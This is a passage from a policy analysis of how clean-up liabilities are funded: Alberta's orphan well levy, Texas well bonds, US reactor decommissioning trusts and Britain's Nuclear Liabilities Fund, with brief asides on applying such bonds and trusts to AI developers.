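The Orphan Well Association is a pooled fund to which Alberta's oil companies pay an annual levy. The Alberta Energy Regulator's *2025/26 Orphan Fund Levy* (2025) raised the total levy by 7 per cent, from C$135 million to C$144.45 million, and its *2026/27 Orphan Fund Levy* (2026) raised it by another 7 per cent, to C$154.56 million.

The regulator set the latest levy on 31 March 2026 and announced the transfer of Long Run's wells nine days later. That transfer doubled the association's inventory, according to the Pembina Institute's *Alberta’s oil and gas cleanup problem is growing*. Even at C$40,000 a well, towards the bottom of the American range, plugging Long Run's wells would cost about C$161 million, more than a year's levy.

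The fund already had a shortfall, which Yewchuk estimated at C$1.2 billion in 2025, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Levy charged to Alberta oil companies too low* (2025). That is almost eight years of the current levy. The Safety Mag's *Alberta landowners challenge orphan well levy over environmental and worker exposure risks* describes a lawsuit in which landowners argue that the regulator set the 2026 levy too low to fund timely clean-up. Taxpayers also support the association through a yearly interest-free loan and have given it grants in the past, according to The Narwhal. As with West Virginia's coal tax, the surviving companies would pay for any increase large enough to close the shortfall.

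### Texas requires a bond from everyone

Alberta collected so little in advance that we cannot tell from its experience whether bonds would have changed anyone's behaviour. Texas provides a better test because it required bonds from only some operators before 2002, under a rule that its legislature extended to all operators in June 2001. An operator with ten wells or fewer could cover them with one $25,000 bond, and the largest operators needed $250,000.

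For the smallest fifth of operators, even a $25,000 bond was about equal to a year's revenue or more. A surety would charge only a fraction of that sum, but it could refuse to issue the bond. The American Economic Association notes that insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. A firm that no surety would back had to put up the money itself or leave the industry.

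Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effects of compulsory bonds in Texas. If small firms had been taking extra risks because they were judgment-proof, meaning they had too few assets to pay for the damage they caused, then requiring every firm to buy a bond should have affected them most.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to be bonded. In any month of that year, Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not. He also compared the rates at which firms left the industry just before and after March 2002, allowing for oil and gas prices and the time of year. He used Louisiana to check that he was not measuring a national change in the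 oil business.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
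| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In his main estimates, Boomhower attributes 5 to 7 percentage points of the 2002 rate to the bond requirement. The comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5 points. The largest firms hardly reacted.

Many small operators sold their leases, the rights to produce oil from particular land. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 per cent of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 9 per cent in the years around it. For their best leases, the share rose from 3.9 to 12.8 per cent. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 per cent when they became bonded, and some high-cost production stopped.

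### Fewer orphan wells and fewer accidents

Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. Part of that drop could reflect fewer departures, but orphan wells per lease also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025. Nearly all the improvement came from the smallest 80% of firms.

Firms leaving during the changeover year explain little of the fall in orphaned wells. Boomhower counts these firms in the "before" group because they never had bonds, so the later improvement would look too large if they had abandoned unusually many wells as they left. But the small firms among them orphaned 0.092 wells per lease, barely more than the average of 0.086 over the previous five years.

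Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent after the law passed, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 1 per cent to one of 38 per cent. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison.

Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the blowout figures cover the whole state and cannot show that newly bonded operators had fewer of them. He also checked every other oil and gas rule that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002. Most of the changes were procedural, such as electronic filing, and were unlikely to have had this effect.

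The study provides strong evidence that compulsory bonds can change firms' behaviour before a default. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care and how much from careless firms leaving. The design also does not show whether all the lost production should have stopped. Some firms that could have paid for their clean-up may have had to close, because a surety charges for its own checks and paperwork as well as for expected losses.

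The largest firms reacted only weakly to the bond. Most of them could already pay for the harm they might cause, so the bond did not expose them to costs they would otherwise have avoided. A well-funded AI developer is in a similar position, so a modest bond may do little to change its behavior.

### What the Texas bonds did not pay for

The Texas bonds changed behaviour even though, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that bonds were smaller than the average cost of plugging orphan wells in 11 of the 13 states compared. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for Texas's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026, and attributes the increase to more and deeper orphan wells and to higher prices for the work.

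As wells age, they also tend to pass to firms less able to pay for plugging them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. These wells later produce about as much oil and gas as similar wells that keep the same owner, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Texas is one of the four states studied (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026), so its bond requirement has not stopped such sales. A large company can sell a nearly exhausted well to a firm that cannot afford to plug it, and a fixed bond that covers many wells may not rise when the firm adds another.

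Utah has recently tried to address this by tying bond size to risk. According to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), operators there must post more security if they have many low-producing wells, and the state has limited the riskiest operators' use of blanket bonds, which cover many wells at once. This raises the upfront cost of buying old wells for a weak company. But an operator whose existing wells decline will still face a larger bond demand just as its revenue falls.

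## Reactor decommissioning trusts in the United States

Reactor owners have to save for decommissioning while the plant is selling electricity, so most of the money should be there before revenue stops. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sets a minimum for each reactor and checks the savings at least every two years. At the end of 2024, the trusts for the country's 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, according to NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026). That is about eight times the coal-mine assurance GAO counted in 2017. The trusts hold invested money, whereas most of the coal assurance was surety companies' promises to pay.

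The NRC's *General Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities* (1988) set up this system. The required sum covers only the radioactive part of decommissioning. Owners need other money to demolish uncontaminated buildings and manage spent fuel, and a separate federal fund exists for the fuel's final disposal.

### The minimum amount

NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* gives the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars. It depends on the type of reactor and on *P*, its heat output in megawatts:

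- for a pressurised water reactor, 75 + 0.0088*P*, or a flat 105 from 3,400 megawatts upwards;
- for a boiling water reactor, 104 + 0.009*P*, or a flat 135 from 3,400 megawatts upwards.

Any reactor below 1,200 megawatts is treated as a 1,200-megawatt reactor. Boiling water reactors need more money largely because their steam goes straight through the turbine and contaminates it.

Each year the owner multiplies the 1986 amount by at least

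adjustment factor = 0.65 *L* + 0.13 *E* + 0.22 *B*,

where *L*, *E* and *B* measure how much labour, energy and the burial of radioactive waste have risen in price. The labour and energy figures come from regional government statistics, and the NRC publishes the burial charges. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial costs twelve times as much, the factor is 4.98. Burial has a weight of only 22 per cent, but it accounts for more than half of that result.

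The minimum therefore depends heavily on a plant's location. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists a minimum of $549 million for each reactor at Vogtle in Georgia and $416 million for each at Comanche Peak in Texas. Both plants appear to start from the flat $105 million, so the difference probably comes from waste burial costs.

The 1986 amounts rest on two engineering studies, completed in 1978 and 1980. Power Magazine identifies the plants studied as Trojan, a pressurised water reactor in Oregon, and Nuclear Project Number 2, a boiling water reactor in Washington state. By 1997, NRC staff were warning that the resulting minimums might not reflect current technology, because dismantling methods and waste disposal had changed (NRC 1997). The NRC adjusts the 1986 amounts for price changes but has never replaced them.

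### Who holds the money

A reactor owner can deposit the whole decommissioning sum in advance or build it up over time in a sinking fund. In either case, the account must be separate from the owner's assets and outside the owner's administrative control. The trustee must be a government agency or an institution whose trust operations a government agency examines.

The NRC also accepts surety bonds, letters of credit and insurance, on terms that address some of the problems mining regulators have had. The issuer must give at least 90 days' notice if it does not intend to renew. If the owner then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full amount into the decommissioning trust before the coverage expires, and nobody has to prove that the owner has defaulted. Montana, by contrast, had to reach a settlement with Pegasus's sureties before they paid.

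The NRC lets a parent company guarantee decommissioning costs if the parent passes a financial test. An owner without a controlling parent can guarantee its own costs, but a majority-owned subsidiary cannot. This restriction is useful because Peabody and Arch supported their coal self-bonds with subsidiaries that looked healthy on paper.

For owners that sell power at unregulated prices, the rules set more detailed limits on how the trustee invests. The trustee may not buy the securities of the owner or of any other nuclear operator, and may hold no more than 10 per cent of the trust in such companies indirectly, for example through a fund. An accident at one plant could lower the share price of every nuclear company, so trusts invested heavily in those shares would lose value just when several owners might need the money. The owner may not pick the investments, but it may manage a fund that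 tracks a market index.

The owner must give the NRC 30 working days' notice before making any important change to the trust agreement, and cannot make the change if the NRC objects. Later managers who would rather spend the money elsewhere therefore cannot rewrite the terms on their own.

### Reading the accounts of one reactor

For each operating reactor, the NRC's table lists the trust's balance at the end of 2024, the balance the NRC expects at shutdown, and the amount the owner has to show, all in 2024 dollars. The expected balance includes investment growth and future payments, and can also include guarantees. The required amount is the formula minimum unless the owner has supplied a detailed estimate for its own site.

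| Reactor | Years to expected shutdown | Trust balance ($m) | Expected balance at shutdown ($m) | Required amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley 2, Alabama | 16 | 687 | 1,039 | 522 |
| Beaver Valley 1, Pennsylvania | 11 | 360 | 415 | 921 (site estimate) |
| Beaver Valley 2, Pennsylvania | 22 | 482 | 755 | 550 |
| Vogtle 3, Georgia | 37 | 39 | 996 | 549 |

Farley Unit 2 is a pressurised water reactor in the same region as Vogtle. Vogtle's minimum implies an adjustment factor of about 5.23, and dividing Farley's $522 million by that factor gives about $99.8 million in 1986 dollars. The NRC's formula gives that amount for a reactor with about 2,820 megawatts of heat output.

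Farley's trust already holds $165 million more than the minimum. When projecting the balance, an owner may normally assume a return of up to 2 per cent a year after inflation, or more if its price regulator has approved a higher rate. At 2 per cent, Farley's $687 million would grow to about $948 million by the expected shutdown in March 2041. The table lists $1,039 million, so the owner must have assumed either new payments of roughly $4.8 million a year or a return of about 2.6 per cent.

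At an annual return of 2 per cent, a balance of about $379 million today would reach the minimum by 2041. The trust could therefore lose 45 per cent of its value immediately and still meet the requirement without another payment from Farley's owner, provided the reactor runs until then.

Vogtle 3 depends much more on running for its full life. Its trust holds 7 per cent of the minimum. Growth at 2 per cent would add only about $43 million by 2062, so nearly all of the expected $996 million has to come from future payments or higher returns. If the reactor closed next year, somebody would have to find more than $500 million. Sinking funds usually have this weakness, which is why the NRC cares so much about who will make the payments.

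### The minimum is not the actual cost

The Beaver Valley site has two pressurised water reactors. The formula gives a decommissioning cost of $550 million for the second, while the owner's estimate for the first is $921 million, 67 per cent more. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a site estimate reflects its own schedule and assumptions, but differences between the reactors can't easily explain a gap that large.

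GAO made a similar comparison for 12 reactors in a 2012 audit. For five of them, the formula covered only 57 to 76 per cent of the detailed estimate. GAO also objected that the NRC said the formula provided "the bulk" of the money without defining how much that was. NRC staff still used the phrase in a February 2026 paper. They accepted that the minimum is not the actual cost and that a site estimate is more accurate, but argued that the minimum ensures owners have the bulk of the money available.

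This defence has some merit. An owner may use its own estimate only if it is at least the formula minimum, so it cannot argue for a lower requirement, as Victoria Gold tried to do with its bond in Yukon. About five years before a reactor is due to close, the owner must give the NRC a preliminary cost estimate, while the reactor still earns some revenue that could make up a shortfall. Many trusts also hold far more than the minimum. But if a reactor closes unexpectedly, its owner may have followed every rule and the trust may still be a third short of what decommissioning requires.

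Beaver Valley 1 also seems to be short by the NRC's table, since its trust should reach $415 million against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC nevertheless found no shortfall, because its staff also count what the trust can earn after shutdown. An owner has up to 60 years to finish decommissioning and can leave the reactor in safe storage for much of that time. At 2 per cent a year, $415 million takes about 40 years to grow to $921 million, even if the owner spends nothing before then.

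Waiting has some technical merit because much of the radioactivity decays. Unlike the delay at idle coal mines, it happens with the money already in a trust, where the company cannot use it for anything else. But a plan that relies on 40 years of growth is sensitive to small errors in the expected return. If the trust earns 1 per cent instead of 2, it reaches only about $618 million.

### When customers could leave

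Until the 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities with a local monopoly. Regulators set the utilities' prices high enough to cover reasonable costs, including payments into the trust. Customers had no other supplier, so they in effect guaranteed whatever the utility had not yet saved. If a reactor closed early, the regulator could let the utility keep charging them until the trust was full.

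States then began to let power companies compete. A company selling electricity at the market price can't raise its price to cover a shortfall in its decommissioning trust. If cheaper power forces its reactor to close, its payments into the trust stop.

The NRC's first plan, in 1996, would have required a reactor owner that lost regulated prices and had no other guaranteed income to guarantee the full estimated cost of decommissioning (NRC 1997). One commenter warned that owners unable to provide so much at once might have to close their reactors early, which would have created the problem the rule was meant to prevent. Wyoming faced the same difficulty with Alpha, but the NRC was dealing with it before the reactor owners were in trouble.

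NRC's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* (1998) adopted a more flexible rule. An owner can rely on a sinking fund alone if the whole cost will be covered by regulated prices or by a government-imposed "non-bypassable" charge, which customers must pay even if they buy their electricity from another supplier. If such income covers only part of the cost, the owner can rely on a sinking fund alone for that part but must secure the rest, for example with a guarantee or with a contract under which a customer pays for decommissioning whether or not the reactor runs.

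One commenter on the draft rule pointed out that a utility might sell investors the right to collect these charges, in which case customers would keep paying but the trust would get nothing. The NRC changed the rule to require that money from the charges be available for decommissioning.

The 1998 rule also required owners to report regularly on their decommissioning funds, starting in March 1999. Each report must give the balance, the amount required, the payments still to come and the assumptions behind the owner's projections. Owners report every two years, or every year once a reactor is within five years of closing or its owner is involved in a merger.

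Competition also meant that some state regulators would no longer supervise the terms of the trusts, as they often had. In December 2002, the NRC therefore adopted the rules on trustees, investments and changes to agreements. The Federal Register notice describes a good deal of opposition. Commenters argued that no reactor owner had ever lacked the money to decommission safely, and that the NRC could not point to a single improper payment from a trust. They particularly disliked having to give notice of withdrawals, which they feared would delay payments to contractors.

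The NRC partly conceded, exempting utilities that still had regulated prices from most of the new terms. But it kept the notice requirement for every owner that wants to withdraw money before its reactor permanently closes, because some utilities might otherwise do so without their state regulator's knowledge.

In 2011 the NRC also changed its rules to prevent "legacy sites", its name for places whose owners cannot finish decommissioning for technical or financial reasons. Owners of closed reactors now have to report every year what they have spent, what remains in the trust and what the rest of the work will cost.

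The rules may soon change again. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that includes more flexible provisions on decommissioning funding, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A separate NRC proposal would relax deadlines for decommissioning several kinds of nuclear site, including reactors, according to ANS's *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection*. The reports seem likely to survive, since eCFR's *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* also requires them every two years under the new rules for future reactors.

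### The 2008 market fall

A trust protects money from the owner and its creditors, but not from investment losses. After share prices fell in 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 nuclear plants how they would make up for the losses. Some provided parent-company guarantees, and the recovery in share prices made up much of the remaining shortfall.

Many owners could get through such a fall without paying much. For example, a reactor might need $500 million in 20 years and have $380 million in its trust. At 2 per cent a year, the trust would grow to $565 million. If it lost a quarter of its value now, it would grow to only $423 million, leaving the owner $77 million short. The owner could deposit $51 million now, pay in about $3.1 million a year until shutdown, or provide a guarantee and wait for the market to recover. If the NRC extended the reactor's licence by 20 years, the remaining $285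 million would grow to $629 million over 40 years, eliminating the shortfall without any payment.

The NRC treats a funding gap that opens between reports as temporary, but an owner that reports a shortfall must correct it by the time its next report is due, which for most operating reactors is two years later. The NRC can also change an owner's payment schedule if it thinks the fund is growing too slowly.

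Two years is long enough that owners are not forced to sell assets in a panic, but a company can go bankrupt before the deadline. The arrangement worked after 2008 largely because reactor owners were still solvent and their plants still made money. An owner that depended on a single unprofitable reactor would be in a worse position, with both its trust and its income falling.

By the end of 2024, all 94 operating reactors met the requirement. Their trusts had grown from about $67 billion two years earlier. Much of the gain probably came from rising markets, so these results are weak evidence of how the trusts would do in another slump.

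### Spending the money after shutdown

eCFR's *Termination of license* sets out how an owner gets at the money. It may use 3 per cent of the formula amount for planning. Once the reactor has closed for good and its fuel is out, the owner sends the NRC a report on how it intends to do the work, and 90 days later it may use another 20 per cent. It can spend the rest only after submitting a detailed cost estimate for the site, which is due within two years of shutdown. At Farley 2, the first two stages would release about $16 million and then $104 million.

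Every withdrawal must also meet three conditions. The money must pay for legitimate decommissioning work. Enough must remain to put the reactor into safe storage and keep it there if something unexpected happens. The withdrawal must not make it harder for the owner to fill any gap in the fund.

A coal company pays for reclamation with its own money and gets its bond back in stages, whereas a reactor owner pays for the work out of the trust. The owner therefore does not need to be rich to finish the job, but somebody has to check that the money is spent on decommissioning.

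The owner of a closed reactor must report every year how the trust compares with the remaining cost, again assuming a return of no more than 2 per cent. If the trust falls short, the same report must include additional security, which is a much shorter deadline than for an operating reactor. If the reactor closed before its licence expired, however, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to collect the missing money, taking the owner's finances into account.

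In the 2026 review, the 23 reactors in decommissioning had about $11.5 billion in their trusts. NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning* lists six whose balances were below the estimated cost of the remaining work. Three Mile Island 1 had the largest gap, with $633 million against an estimated $892 million, but its schedule ran until 2081, giving the trust decades to grow. Fermi 1 in Michigan had $3.1 million for work estimated at $27.5 million, and the energy company DTE had guaranteed $35 million to cover the difference. At Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, electricity customers will pay any shortfall through a non-bypassable charge.

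Early closure has not always left a trust short of money. Vermont Yankee shut in 2014 with a licence that ran to 2032, and at the end of 2024 its trust held $114 million for an estimated $72 million of remaining work. But the plant had run for more than 40 years, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen if a new reactor like Vogtle 3 closed early.

### Companies that take over closed reactors

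Some utilities transfer their closed reactors to specialist companies such as Holtec and NorthStar. The company takes over the licence, the trust and the duty to finish decommissioning. If it does the job for less than the trust holds, it generally keeps the difference.

Because the company keeps any money left in the trust, it has a good reason to work quickly and avoid waste, which a utility that can recover its costs from customers may lack. It can also move experienced crews and equipment from one reactor to the next. If a trust holds $500 million and the company finishes for $420 million, it makes $80 million and the public gets a clean site, possibly decades earlier.

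But the company may not be able to cover a loss. If the same job costs $600 million and the company has only $50 million of its own, it cannot pay the last $50 million. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. Some of the cost may then fall on the state, or on the previous owner if a contract or court requires it to pay.

The annual reports should reveal an overrun while there is still money left, and the company then has to provide more security. That requirement helps only if the company can get the security. A surety is unlikely to offer cheap cover to a small company halfway through an overspent job, as Alpha would probably have found in 2015. It would be safer to ask for a guarantee from the selling utility, or for a cash reserve, before approving the transfer.

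At the end of 2024, several of Holtec's trusts held comfortably more than the estimated cost of the work. Pilgrim in Massachusetts held $485 million for an estimated $212 million of work, and the three Indian Point units in New York together held $1.66 billion for $1.26 billion. Not all of the surplus would be profit, because the NRC can also permit a company to use its trust for managing spent fuel or restoring the site.

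When GE Hitachi transferred its two small Vallecitos reactors to NorthStar in March 2025, it got its surety bonds back. A trust at BNY Mellon now holds cash for the decommissioning, which NorthStar expects to cost about $24 million. The public no longer relies on a surety to pay, but the trust could fall short if the work costs more than NorthStar estimated.

### Misuse of trust money

In 2002, opponents of the notice requirement argued that nobody could name an improper payment from a trust. The NRC found four in 2023 and 2024, all at sites run by Holtec. They totaled $266,000, with $84,000 at Pilgrim, $63,000 at Indian Point, $62,000 at Oyster Creek and $57,000 at Palisades.

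That is a tiny amount next to trusts worth billions, and it did not threaten the clean-up at any of these sites. It is more worrying that the payments came to light during routine visits by NRC inspectors, who mainly check safety. NRC OIG's *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), carried out by the accounting firm Crowe for the NRC's internal watchdog, found that these inspectors had no financial background or training. The NRC's financial specialists concentrate on whether a trust holds enough money and do not examine its spending in detail, so nobody can be confident that $266,000 is the full total.

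Crowe found other gaps in the checks:

- Once decommissioning has begun, most owners can withdraw money without telling the NRC beforehand. Two had licences that required notice, but NRC staff knew of only one.
- A notice that Crowe examined gave no purpose beyond a general reference to radiological decommissioning.
- The NRC has a programme of spot checks on owners' funding reports, but its staff rarely use it.

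Crowe also compared actual with estimated spending in 62 annual reports from 2020 to 2024. Costs exceeded the estimate in 49 of them (79 per cent). The owner gave a reasonable explanation in 38 of these cases and gave none in the other 11. Seven of those 11 were at least 25 per cent over the estimate, the level at which the NRC's staff normally investigate.

These figures don't show that 79 per cent of decommissioning projects are over budget. A company that does next year's work early will exceed this year's estimate without spending more overall, and one slow, expensive project can appear in several annual reports. Some of the excess is probably real, though, because early work in one year should lower spending in another, and only 13 reports came in below the estimate.

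Crowe nevertheless judged the NRC's oversight adequate, though it recommended financial training for inspectors, closer review of spending and written procedures. NRC staff told Crowe that they already understood their responsibilities and that writing everything down would take more effort than it was worth. That may be true while experienced staff remain, but decommissioning a reactor can take 60 years, so anyone who approves the first withdrawal will probably have left before the work is finished.

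The disputed spending also shows why a trust needs a clear definition of what it can pay for. The NRC can reject an expense because its rules define what counts as decommissioning. A trust for AI safety would need an equally usable definition, or its managers could charge ordinary product work to it.

### When a closed reactor restarts

Rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres, has led owners to bring closed reactors back. Palisades in Michigan, which was to be the first US reactor to restart after a permanent shutdown, officially regained operating status in August 2025. The owners of Three Mile Island 1, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Duane Arnold in Iowa plan to restart those reactors too.

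A restart creates an unusual risk for the trust. The owner needs a lot of money for repairs and had already begun spending from a trust that can hold hundreds of millions of dollars. The Palisades trust held $569 million at the end of 2024. The same workers may also do both decommissioning and restart work on the same day, which makes it easy to charge their time to the wrong account.

The main protection is the ordinary rule that trust money can pay only for decommissioning. The NRC also added a licence condition on how Palisades, the restarting plant, may use its trust. It recorded its staff's work on the restart in a separate file from their work on decommissioning, which makes the two easier to tell apart. When Palisades changed status, the NRC began using only the restart file.

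Holtec kept withdrawing money after deciding to restart the reactor. It told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and gave the dates and amounts. Crowe did not report that any of these later withdrawals were improper. But it found no rule or guidance requiring an owner in this position to give such details, and suggested making owners notify the NRC of every withdrawal during a restart.

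When a reactor restarts, the stricter withdrawal rules apply again, and its owner must again show that the trust will meet the minimum. A restart can help the trust by giving it more time to grow. If the $633 million at Three Mile Island 1 earned 2 per cent a year for another 20 years with no withdrawals, it would grow to about $941 million, which is more than the owner's end-of-2024 estimate of $892 million for decommissioning. But if the restarted reactor failed after a few years, the trust would have gained little, and the owner might have borrowed heavily for the repairs.

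## Nuclear funds and the state: Britain, Germany and the US Nuclear Waste Fund

American reactor owners pay into their own decommissioning trusts, and the NRC mainly checks that the trusts hold enough money. The state plays a larger part in other nuclear funds. Britain set up a fund to keep decommissioning costs away from taxpayers, but the government guarantees that fund. Germany took about €24 billion from its power companies and in return accepted the risk of storing their waste. The US government collected a fee for disposing of spent fuel but has not yet opened a repository for it.

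### What British Energy's fund left out

In 1996 the British government sold eight nuclear stations to private investors as a company called British Energy, raising £2.1 billion. The company was to pay for decommissioning the stations and dealing with their spent fuel. The government also created a segregated fund for decommissioning, to which British Energy was to make regular payments. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) puts the fund's initial public endowment at £232 million.

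A minister told Parliament that the fund would pay for all three stages of decommissioning except defuelling, the removal of used fuel from the reactor (Hansard, 1996). British Energy would have to pay for that itself.

This was a serious omission because defuelling comes first, just after a station has stopped earning money. It removes 99 per cent of the radioactivity from a site, so nobody can safely put it off for long. In 2021–22 the stations' later owner estimated that defuelling seven of them would cost between £3.1 billion and £8.0 billion. A closed station costs about £140 million a year to look after while it still holds fuel, and £25 million to £35 million a year once the fuel is removed.

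The sale could not relieve the government of final responsibility either. International treaties required Britain to keep its nuclear sites safe and manage their waste if no company could, so the liabilities would return to the state if British Energy failed.

### How British Energy ran out of money

The government then changed the electricity market in ways that hurt the company. The National Audit Office's *Risk Management* (2004) explains that the Department of Trade and Industry expected more competition to lower wholesale prices by at least 10 to 15 per cent, which British Energy could have survived. Prices fell by about 40 per cent. The company had also agreed to pay the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels to reprocess its fuel, at prices that rose with inflation regardless of the price of electricity.

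British Energy kept paying dividends until July 2002, two months before it asked for a rescue, because it feared its share price would collapse if it stopped. A bank lending to the company could have insisted on seeing its accounts and might have restricted those payments. The department had no such rights, although it backed liabilities worth billions.

In spring 2000, British Energy first told the department that it was worried about its future. The department's advisers examined the company's internal accounts only in early 2002, at the company's invitation, and found it highly vulnerable. The department still decided to wait until British Energy was in obvious public distress, partly because earlier help might have broken European rules on state aid.

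The National Audit Office later recommended that, in future privatisations, departments consider giving liabilities of this kind priority over a struggling company's other debts. Canada's Supreme Court gave oil-well clean-up a similar priority in Redwater. Priority would have helped the British government only if the government had also stopped the company from paying out the money beforehand.

### The rescue and the cash sweep

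On 5 September 2002 British Energy asked the government for help, and it received credit of up to £410 million. The Department of Trade and Industry normally let failing companies close, but the government could not credibly threaten to let British Energy fail. The electricity grid's operator warned that without the company's stations in England and Wales, demand would exceed supply by 20 per cent by January 2003. The National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006) adds that the stations would have had to keep their fuel for many years, because there was not enough capacity elsewhere to receive it.

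The department's advisers estimated that restructuring the company would cost taxpayers £1.4 billion to £2.5 billion, and that putting it into administration, a form of insolvency, would cost £1.2 billion to £2.5 billion. Because the estimates were so close, the department chose restructuring mainly to avoid administration's other risks, such as losing experienced staff at the stations.

Under the deal, completed in January 2005, the government took over the company's existing contracts for spent fuel. The segregated fund became the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which took on the remaining fuel costs and the cost of decommissioning, now including defuelling. The government guaranteed to cover any shortfall.

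In return, British Energy had to pay the fund £20 million a year, plus a small amount for fuel loaded at its Sizewell B station and 65 per cent of its free cash flow. The *Forty-Third Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, objected that there was "virtually no link" between these contributions and the size of the liabilities.

Under the 65 per cent payment, called the cash sweep, the company would pay £130 million in a year when it had £200 million of free cash, and nothing in a year when it had none. Unlike a fixed charge, the sweep could therefore never push the company into bankruptcy, which was the danger when Wyoming demanded $411 million from Alpha. But a fund financed this way gets least in a slump, when the guarantor is most likely to need the money.

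Electricity prices rose soon after the deal. In January 2005 the company's expected contributions were worth about £3.8 billion, a little less than its liabilities of £4.1 billion. By February 2006 the contributions were worth £7.8 billion and the liabilities £5.3 billion. The company's main creditors, who had exchanged £834 million of loans for bonds and nearly all the shares, gained even more in proportion. Their holdings were worth £3.9 billion by then, while the old shareholders had lost 87 per cent of their money.

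The higher figure for liabilities came from the first new estimates since 1996, which the department did not have when it agreed to the restructuring. It argued that the estimates would have taken a long time to produce and would not have changed its decision, because most of the costs would have fallen on the state anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the rescue but not of the price, because the department could not know how much to ask of the company's creditors without knowing how large a burden it was taking off them.

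The fund sold part of its interest in British Energy for £2.3 billion in 2007. It received another £4.4 billion in 2009, when EDF Energy, the British arm of the French power company EDF, bought the whole business. The two sales raised almost five times the £1.4 billion that the stations' operators had contributed directly by March 2021. The fund's largest gain came from owning a stake in a power company at the right time. If electricity prices had fallen again, it might have received very little.

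### A guarantor that borrows from the fund

The government's guarantee survived the sale to EDF Energy. The National Audit Office found that officials had not formally assessed how the sale might affect the risk to taxpayers. The cost estimates kept rising afterwards, and in constant prices they went from £12.6 billion in 2005 to £23.5 billion in 2021. These figures are the sum of all the future bills, whereas the £5.3 billion estimate of 2006 was the amount that would have to be invested at the time to pay them.

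The fund's investments also did badly. It kept about 80 per cent of its money in the National Loans Fund, a Treasury account that earned around 0.1 per cent for most of the seven years to 2021. For most of that period, the fund needed to earn 5.6 or 5.7 per cent a year overall to meet its liabilities, and it missed its target every year. To reach that target, the other 20 per cent of its money would have had to earn almost 28 per cent a year.

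A review commissioned by the fund's trustees concluded that they should take all the money out of the Treasury account and invest it elsewhere. That would have increased public sector net debt, because the government was in effect borrowing from the fund. In 2020 the Treasury instead agreed to contribute £5.1 billion of public money on condition that the fund put it into the same account, which meant the government immediately borrowed it back.

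A second contribution of £5.6 billion followed in March 2022. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025) attributes it mainly to a rise in corporation tax, which the fund pays to the government. The two contributions total £10.7 billion, but taxpayers had lost less than that by then, because much of the money was only moving between public accounts and taxpayers bear the cost when the fund spends it.

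The fund had paid out £395 million by March 2021 and £2.4 billion by March 2025, including about £0.6 billion in the final year. It still held £20.7 billion, against expected bills of £27.2 billion through 2121. Higher interest rates helped it beat its overall return target for the first time in 2024–25, and its projections showed a surplus.

The surplus depends heavily on the smaller part of the fund, a portfolio of private investments worth £4.1 billion. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund expects this portfolio to exceed £30 billion in today's money in about 30 years. Without new deposits, the portfolio would have to grow by almost 7 per cent a year after inflation, but over the past ten years it earned 6.9 per cent before inflation. The forecast therefore either assumes transfers from the Treasury account or is very optimistic.

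Nuclear Engineering International's *Closing the circle* also describes the fund's investment in Sizewell C, a new nuclear station. The NRC restricts this kind of investment for American reactor owners that sell power at unregulated prices.

In 2022 MPs saw a significant risk that costs would rise further and strain the fund, according to World Nuclear News' *UK parliament committee reviews AGR decommissioning funding*. Early closure is one cause of higher costs. Dungeness B's unexpected closure in 2021 was estimated to cost the fund an extra £0.5 billion to £1.0 billion.

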